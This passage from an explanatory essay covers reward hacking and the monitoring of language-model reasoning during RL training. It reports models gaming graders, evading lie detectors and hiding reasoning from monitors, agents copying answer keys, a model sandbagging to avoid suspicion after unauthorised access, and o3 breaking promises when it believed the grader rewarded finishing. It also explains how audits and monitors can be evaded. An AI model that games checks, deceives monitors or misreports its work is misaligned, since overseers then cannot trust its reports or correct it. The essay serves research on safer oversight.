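The company found more leaks and published new estimates in August, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

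| Model | Estimated share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes, judging by SHADE-Arena, that the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, but it sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. According to a Benzinga article on Webull, new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes.

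After the April disclosure, Redwood Research had criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought), which counted two earlier incidents. Graders had been able to see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

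The review suggests that inspecting the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

If 0.01% were affected, it would be only about 1%. For smaller leaks, Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning, and nothing else, in sampled episodes and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also notes that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on readable reasoning to argue that the model was safe.

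The same review praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its models too. These models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' rewards, and a score for how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

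Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that weak or rare pressure could matter in a very large training run without showing up in either measure.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. That would be 15 of every million trajectories overall. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning on other subjects stayed the same. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed this general kind of evidence. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to cause harm.

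OpenAI had also run experiments in which grading the model's reasoning didn't change several properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model did. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties OpenAI examined, but thought rare admissions might disappear at a different rate.

### Obfuscation when nobody grades the reasoning

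Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. The same weights produce an agent's reasoning and its output, so habits trained into one can carry over to the other. Redwood Research suspects that this spillover has done more than the accidental exposures to make Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning.

A faulty reward for the output can also make reasoning uninformative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks, using rewards that did not depend on the reasoning. For each task, they trained one copy on a correct reward and another on a reward that favoured something other than what the prompt asked for. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it.

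The copies trained on faulty rewards hacked them in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the other copies. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models wrote about staying within the limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence.

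Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the prompt no longer contradicted the reward. The monitor still missed many of the long answers. It did better with one model, whose reasoning listed the many topics the answer would cover.

These monitors didn't see the answers, and a simple word count would have caught every answer that broke the limit. The 18% figure therefore reflects how informative the reasoning was, not how much a grader with a full view would miss. But the experiment weakens the case for relying on readable reasoning as a safeguard when the grader sees little. If a grader rewards the wrong outputs because its view is narrow, training on those rewards can make the reasoning uninformative too.

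The risk varies by task. If a model needs to work through several steps to carry out a hack, those steps are harder to leave out. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview, which performs better on complex tasks when it reasons in text. In a test on mathematics problems, paraphrasing this text didn't reduce the model's performance, so it didn't seem to depend on meaning hidden in the exact wording. But some misconduct, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may need little reasoning.

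Models are also still poor at deliberately controlling what appears in their reasoning, which is mildly reassuring. But Korbak and colleagues warn that direct training pressure could still make that reasoning less useful.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the agent could keep the reward for cheating as long as its reasoning didn't reveal the cheating. Other researchers have tried the opposite incentive, using training that favours reasoning in which the model reveals what it is doing.

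Yan and Hewitt did this without grading the reasoning separately. They trained a model once, collected attempts with different rewards, and had another model write eight descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, but updated the model as though the description hadn't been there, so that it learned to state the objective unprompted.

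The monitor then flagged 85% of the hacks, up from 18%. The models still hacked in 79% of cases, so the method mainly improved detection. It also caused some false alarms, particularly when a model trained on the correct reward described that reward in its reasoning.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) grades the reasoning directly. It adds something to the prompt that can influence the model's answer, then makes two separate calls to a judge model. The first call gets the answer without the reasoning and checks whether the answer matches the outcome the addition encourages. The second gets the reasoning without the answer and checks whether the reasoning openly gives the addition as a reason and commits to that outcome. The reward is 4 if both checks pass, −2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

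A model whose answer was influenced by the addition earns six points more for disclosing the influence than for hiding it. If it discloses, it also earns four points more than a model that ignores the addition. This reward is acceptable in exercises meant to teach disclosure, but in ordinary agent training it would encourage open cheating. Confession training avoids this by scoring honesty separately from the task.

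Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead train the model to increase the mutual information between its reasoning C and its output O,

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the output O before reading the reasoning C, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. Suppose an agent reports half of its failures honestly and hides the other half. If its reasoning always shows which it will do, reading it removes the entire one bit of uncertainty about that choice. If the reasoning is the same in both cases, reading it removes none.

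This training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning hadn't degraded. The formula doesn't require the information to be readable by people, so a model could in principle satisfy it with a private code. But judged monitorability also improved, which suggests this didn't happen here. Anwar and colleagues propose the method as a separate training stage that would supplement the policy of protecting reasoning from direct pressure.

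These results suggest that a rule against all training on reasoning is too broad. Penalising reasoning that mentions misconduct gives the agent a reason to conceal the misconduct, but rewarding an accurate account may not. The rule still makes sense as a default, because the methods that reward disclosure are new and a developer may not notice if one of them fails.

A monitor can also get more information without any change to training. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that a model is easier to monitor when it is asked follow-up questions and the monitor is given the reasoning behind the model's replies.

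### Training with a lie detector

An agent doesn't choose its internal states as it chooses its words, so they might seem safer to grade than its reasoning. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps set the reward.

Cundy and Gleave built a data set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. The detector was a linear probe that read a model's internal states as the model processed an answer. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

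They trained language models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on these labels using either GRPO or DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from answers it writes itself. With DPO, the model learns from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it has little opportunity to discover new ways to evade the detector.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
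|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the original data. With DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detection.

The earlier formula for when lying pays would have given false reassurance. With s = 2, h = 1 and L = 1, the threshold is

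(2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3,

so honesty should pay if the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, an ordinary lie earns only 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. But the trained model didn't tell ordinary lies. It learned to tell the kind that the detector missed, and each of those earned close to 2. A detection rate measured before training can therefore be far too high for the lies that training will produce.

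The penalty for moving too far from the original model also affected how often the model deceived. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought deception towards zero, and weakening it led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave could raise detection from 68% to 91% by accepting false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, which may be acceptable if a person reviews whatever the detector flags.

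Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies. They also recommend methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for departing from a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. Limiting exploration may be hard for agents, because reinforcement learning depends on it. Cundy and Gleave also doubt whether a strong penalty is practical for the largest models.

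The experiment used one artificial data set and a model that its developers had already trained to be honest. The detector read the original model's internal states rather than those of the model being trained. The trained model evaded the detector by changing what it wrote, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would learn to hide a lie in its own internal states.

### How far to trust tools that read internal states

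*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods based on internal states are more promising than monitors that see only a model's behaviour. These methods could catch lies that leave no trace in the text, and FAR.AI hopes they could also help train honest models.

A model's written reasoning can leave things out. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in a small share of training episodes the model considered, without writing about it, how its work would be graded. But von Klinski and colleagues found that probes meant to detect truth can instead detect obedience or a likely answer, even before a model is trained against them.

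In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic took some reassurance from examining the internal states of recent models, but said it had done only a limited amount of this work.

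## Choosing what the grader sees and when it checks

A developer has several options between a grader that reads only the final message and one that reads the whole trajectory. The grader can receive facts that the agent never saw, or it can read the full record of only some episodes. The developer must also decide how to handle episodes that the grader flags, and whether to exclude some evidence from the reward.

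All of these options need information from outside the ordinary grading. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose a developer logs every prompt, answer, verdict and weight change during training. The accepted wrong answers got the same verdicts as correct ones, so the log would look the same if they had all been correct. A monitor using only this log would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Someone who knows the subject could do better by rereading the answers, but that knowledge comes from outside the log.

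### Facts the agent never sees

Hidden tests and reference answers are common sources of outside information. When building a pipeline task for training, the developer could include a sale at 8 p.m. on Friday and give the grader the correct daily totals. Comparing the agent's totals with these would expose the time-zone error, which a grader could easily miss even with the agent's complete transcript. It would also show whether the agent's claim of success was true, so the grader could penalise only false claims.

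This fails if the reference is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The weights never change, but the score selects behaviour much as a reward does. In one legal task, a software fault had reversed some human verdicts, so the answer key listed a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the faulty key.

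Giving the grader the expected answers also fails if the agent can find them. In some of Wahi's early tests, agents could read files, and their workspace still held the results of earlier runs. They opened the old results and copied the expected answer for the current case. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% with a clean workspace and no tools.

One faulty case revealed the cheating. Its answer key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no agent reading honestly would do, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the key. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose. They are easy to make, but an agent can avoid detection by not scoring too well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers,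 then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Developers can keep the answers out of the agent's workspace until grading, as LEGO-RL did with its tests. Feedback during the task can still leak the answers. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

### Judging with hindsight

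A grader can detect some false reports only by seeing their consequences. In *RLHS*, evaluators rate an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next. Across three consultancy tasks and experiments with people, this training produced more useful advice than standard RLHF, which relies on immediate feedback. Users remained highly satisfied, and some of the improvement carried over between tasks.

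For the pipeline, the grader could wait until the shop's accountant reconciles the month's takings, but that would be slow, and the result would depend on many things besides the agent's work. A model could instead predict what the accountant will find, but if it also fails to account for time zones, it will predict that the books balance. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss effects that work through several stages.

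### How many episodes to audit

A developer who can't afford to give the grader a full view of every episode can audit a share of them. Suppose ordinary grading catches 5% of false claims and an audit catches 90%. If the developer audits a random share a of episodes, the overall chance of catching a false claim is

0.05(1 − a) + 0.90a = 0.05 + 0.85a.

The rewards used earlier were 1 for an accepted claim of success and 0.2 for an admitted failure. With these rewards, an agent that has failed earns more on average by admitting it once the chance of a false claim being caught exceeds 0.8/(1 + L), where L is the loss when caught.

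| Loss when caught (L) | False claims the grader must catch | Episodes to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 88% |
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% |

At L = 0, an agent caught lying loses only the reward, so the developer has to audit nearly nine in ten episodes. If admitting failure also earned nothing, lying would earn more on average even when the developer audited every episode, because audits miss 10% of false claims.

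The table assumes that ordinary grading can also trigger the penalty. This is risky if the grader is only guessing, because it would penalise true claims as well. The developer could instead reserve the penalty for audits and let ordinary grading only withhold the reward, but the share to audit would rise from 18% to about 21%.

The calculation also assumes that audits stay as effective as they were before training. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell the lies that their detector missed. If agents learned to make false claims that audits caught only half the time, the developer would have to audit 33% of episodes at L = 3.

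Moya and colleagues showed in a simple experiment that partial audits can be enough. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The researchers adjusted the model's weights directly, away from the errors found in the audits, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward.

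### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

A developer who can afford few audits might compensate with a larger penalty. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Jeremy Bentham had argued in 1789 that punishments should grow as they become less certain. If an accepted false claim earns 1 and the grader catches it with probability p, the claim loses reward on average when

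L > (1 − p)/p.

With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 99. With a 0.1% chance, it has to exceed 999.

In Saunders's example, an agent writes a critical analysis using a large library. The grader can't compare the text with every book, so it checks a random selection and heavily penalises any plagiarism it finds. If the grader has some chance of picking the book the agent copied, and the penalty is large enough, knowingly copying lowers the agent's expected reward.

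An agent that isn't sure whether it has broken the rule may become too cautious. Saunders imagines one choosing whether to write an essay about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. So much has been written about Shakespeare that an original essay may accidentally resemble several books. The agent therefore picks the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable.

The pipeline agent could face the same problem. Suppose the developer sets the penalty at 99 to deter lies that the grader catches 1% of the time. The agent is 98% sure that its repair works, and if it is wrong, the grader has a 50% chance of noticing. Claiming success then earns

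0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 99) = 0

on average, so the agent does better to report a failure and collect 0.2. The agent also gains by choosing methods whose faults would be hard to detect.

Saunders suggests scaling each penalty to the chance of detecting that violation, but thinks it unrealistic to know this chance exactly. A low estimate would still deter deliberate violations, though it would remove only some of the excess caution.

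### Why large, rare penalties teach little

Saunders assumes an agent that understands the penalty and weighs it in advance, but training updates the agent only on episodes that occur. If 1% of episodes contain a false claim and the grader catches one in a thousand of these, training with 256 episodes per step will apply a penalty about once every 390 steps and reinforce the uncaught false claims in the meantime.

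Common training methods also limit the effect of a penalty. Many subtract a group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A huge penalty increases the standard deviation, which reduces the penalty's effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that in a group of K attempts, the adjusted score of a single penalised attempt can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K. As the penalty grows, every other attempt's score approaches 1/√K.

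With eight attempts, these limits are −2.47 and 0.35. A penalty of a million therefore has almost the same effect as a penalty of a hundred. Training also reinforces the other seven attempts about equally, including any lies the grader missed.

In one calculation, four of eight attempts are hacks and four are honest failures. With no audits, a measure of how strongly training favours the hacks is 0.468. Auditing all the hacks changes it to −0.468. Auditing a random 28% of the hacks, with penalties scaled up to compensate, gives 0.016, so training still slightly favours hacking.

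Scaled penalties can work if the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the researchers' arithmetic task, these penalties suppressed hacking, but the models solved a share of new problems 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with a smaller fixed penalty and carefully chosen audits.

### Which episodes to audit

In the main experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, a model solved programming problems but could also replace the function that ran the tests. Passing earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a hack caught in an audit −2.5. At the start, about a quarter of attempts were hacks. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the researchers could audit a third of those that passed.

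| Audits | Share of attempts that were hacks, last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random attempts | 46% to 56% |
| All passing attempts at random problems | 36% to 52% |
| Problems with the fewest passing attempts first | Near zero |

The random audits failed because they caught only about a third of hacks. Under the incentive condition, honesty earns a higher expected reward than hacking only if the grader catches more than (3.5 − 0.5)/(3.5 + 2.5) = 50% of them.

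Auditing the problems with the fewest passes worked because an audit prevents more harm there. Training reinforces a hack most when few other attempts at the problem earn a reward, as on the hard problems that Lyu and colleagues studied. Early in training, these audits also found a hack 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 46% for audits of random problems. They needed about half as many checks overall because fewer attempts passed as the hacks disappeared.

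Targeted auditing works only if it covers enough attempts. Auditing 20% of passing attempts was enough in both runs, but at 10%, hacking stayed above 40%. Lowering the reward for a caught hack to −11.5 helped only temporarily at the 10% rate. Hacking fell to 2%, then rose back to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when training continued.

Meeting the incentive condition doesn't guarantee that hacking stops. When a caught hack earns −11.5, catching more than 20% of hacks should be enough to deter them. But auditing a random 40% of groups failed to suppress hacking in either run, probably because rewards are divided by their standard deviation within each group. If all the passing attempts in a group are hacks, an audited group discourages hacking about as strongly as an unaudited one encourages it, however large the penalty. Auditing individual attempts at the same rate worked in one run,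 but in the other hacking rose to 13.7%.

Applied to the pipeline, this approach would first audit the tasks on which few attempts claim success. But an agent that lies on most attempts makes a hard task look easy. In runs where a caught hack earned no less than an honest failure, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were on problems with at least 12 passes out of 16. The problems with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen problems did. The experiments also used small models and a reliable auditor. If the auditor had blind spots, training would favour hacks that exploited them.

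### Penalising a false claim or discarding it

When the grader flags an episode, the developer can lower its reward or discard the episode so that it doesn't affect the weights. Suppose eight attempts at the pipeline repair all fail. Seven admit it and earn 0.2 each, while the eighth claims success and the grader catches it. If the developer discards the eighth, the other seven have equal rewards and the agent learns nothing. If the false claim earns −1 instead, the average reward is 0.05, so training reinforces the seven honest reports, which scored above it, and discourages the lie.

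When the grader mistakenly rejects a real repair, penalising it does more damage than discarding it, because a penalty trains the agent not to do such work, while discarding only wastes a good example.

The programming task described above comes from an earlier benchmark that compared the two methods. Without either, the trained model hacked 79% of problems. The benchmark's penalty took away the reward for passing but left the 0.5 for correctly formatted code.

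With a perfect detector, the model hacked about 0% of problems after training that penalized detected hacks and 0.9% after training that discarded them. Discarding was less effective because some attempts solved the problem and also replaced the test function. These attempts didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in training and reinforced the habit of replacing the test function.

Imperfect detectors widened the difference between penalising flagged attempts and discarding them. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged attempts and in one that penalised them. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 classified only about half of attempts correctly during training but flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that discarded flagged attempts.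 With detectors of equal accuracy, discarding harmed the model's programming slightly less than penalising did.

The benchmark's creators also traced how each method could fail. In one run, the detector flagged more than half of all attempts, so the few hacks it missed made up much of what remained. In a run with penalties, the detector caught 90% of hacks, but a hack still earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

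on average, compared with 0.5 for most honest failures.

A caught false claim should therefore earn less than an honest admission of failure. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this matters even when the developer audits everything. When caught hacks earned the same reward as honest failures, hacking remained at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs. Lowering the reward for caught hacks to −2.5 eliminated hacking in all three. This penalty is safest when the audit gives strong evidence of a lie. If the evidence is weak, discarding the episode does less harm.

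Either method gives the agent a reason to evade the detector. In the benchmark's runs where hacking took hold, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers.

### Evidence kept out of the reward

A developer can also reserve some evidence for measuring how far the agent has misled the grader. For the pipeline, an engineer could check a random sample of accepted repairs by hand and never use the results in training. If the grader accepts more and more repairs but the share that work doesn't rise, the agent has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the grader. The sample has to be random because audits aimed at suspicious episodes would overstate the rate of false reports. If the engineer checks 300 accepted repairs and finds no false reports, the true rate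 is probably below 1%.

Developers often hold back test cases in a similar way. Wahi divides the cases before optimisation starts, lets the rewriting model see only one part and records only the overall score on the rest. In a set of 100 legal cases, scores rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 used for optimisation and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests real improvement.

New cases don't help if the same judge grades them and the agent has learned to exploit that judge. In another of Wahi's systems, the rewriting model instructed the agent to fill its explanations with terms the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The judge would probably have scored its explanations just as highly on new cases. Exposing the problem requires a different check, such as having an expert compare the reported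 defects with the contracts. The chain of thought can also serve as held-out evidence if developers keep it out of the reward.

Held-out evidence loses value when developers act on it repeatedly. If they keep changing the training until a held-out measure improves, they may end up with an agent that makes that measure misleading too. This puts much less optimization pressure on the measure than training puts on a reward. Choosing the best of 16 trained models uses the evidence 16 times, while 1,000 training steps with 256 episodes each use the reward 256,000 times.

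### Honesty that depends on the grader

An agent might pass all these checks and still be honest only when it expects to be checked. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

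The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leaders demand honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, but never showed a model acting on either.

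Giving the leaders the opposite preference mattered because a model that had learned only that the grader rewards honesty might have inferred that everyone else wanted honesty too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve such a statement or suspect a test.

Each copy then received a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The copy could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

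| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

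The researchers also varied beliefs about harmless matters, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the grader's supposed preference gained influence relative to those of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The other three changed much less relative to one another. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

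This is strong evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes about its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the models' beliefs, though that wouldn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger in the late version.

The released o3 had further training and behaved differently in some tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that misconduct in the task with regulatory reports fell from 95.2% in the late version to 0.7% in the released model. Written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down. In a test of whether a model would falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task, written reasoning about graders and oversight fell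 only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

If the agent is honest only because it might be checked, audits have to be unpredictable. In the earlier example, auditing 18% of episodes was enough at L = 3. But if the agent could tell which episodes the developer would audit, it could be honest in those and lie in the rest, and the audits would find almost no lies. Ordinary grading catches only 5% of false claims, so each lie would earn 0.8 on average, compared with 0.2 for honesty.

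### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

Much everyday misreporting may not involve any belief about a grader. Some observers distinguish reward-seeking, which adapts to evidence about what earns reward, from reflexes, which training reinforced and which appear whether or not they are useful. They point out that a model may agree that its user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and then make another. A model trying to please the user, or to please a judge acting for the user, should change its behaviour. On this view, the faults Greenblatt described are mostly reflexes.

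This is compatible with the OpenAI and Apollo Research results if models pursue reward mainly in tasks that look like graded exercises. It would also explain why some people who use these models every day almost never see them cheat. But ordinary use also differs from training in that users often give short tasks and correct the model as it works, while training tasks can be long and unsupervised. Greenblatt also gave his agents long tasks, so the length of a task and the lack of supervision could matter more than whether the task looks like an exercise.

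The effect of audits depends on why the agent makes false reports. If they are a reflex, penalising them in training should make them less common even in work that nobody will check. If the agent makes them to get reward, the same penalties may only teach it to be honest when it expects an audit.

A developer could compare the two explanations by giving an agent the same failed repair twice, once with signs that someone will read the logs and once with signs that nobody will. Similar rates of false reports would suggest that the false reports are a reflex. The comparison is weaker if the model recognises it as a test.
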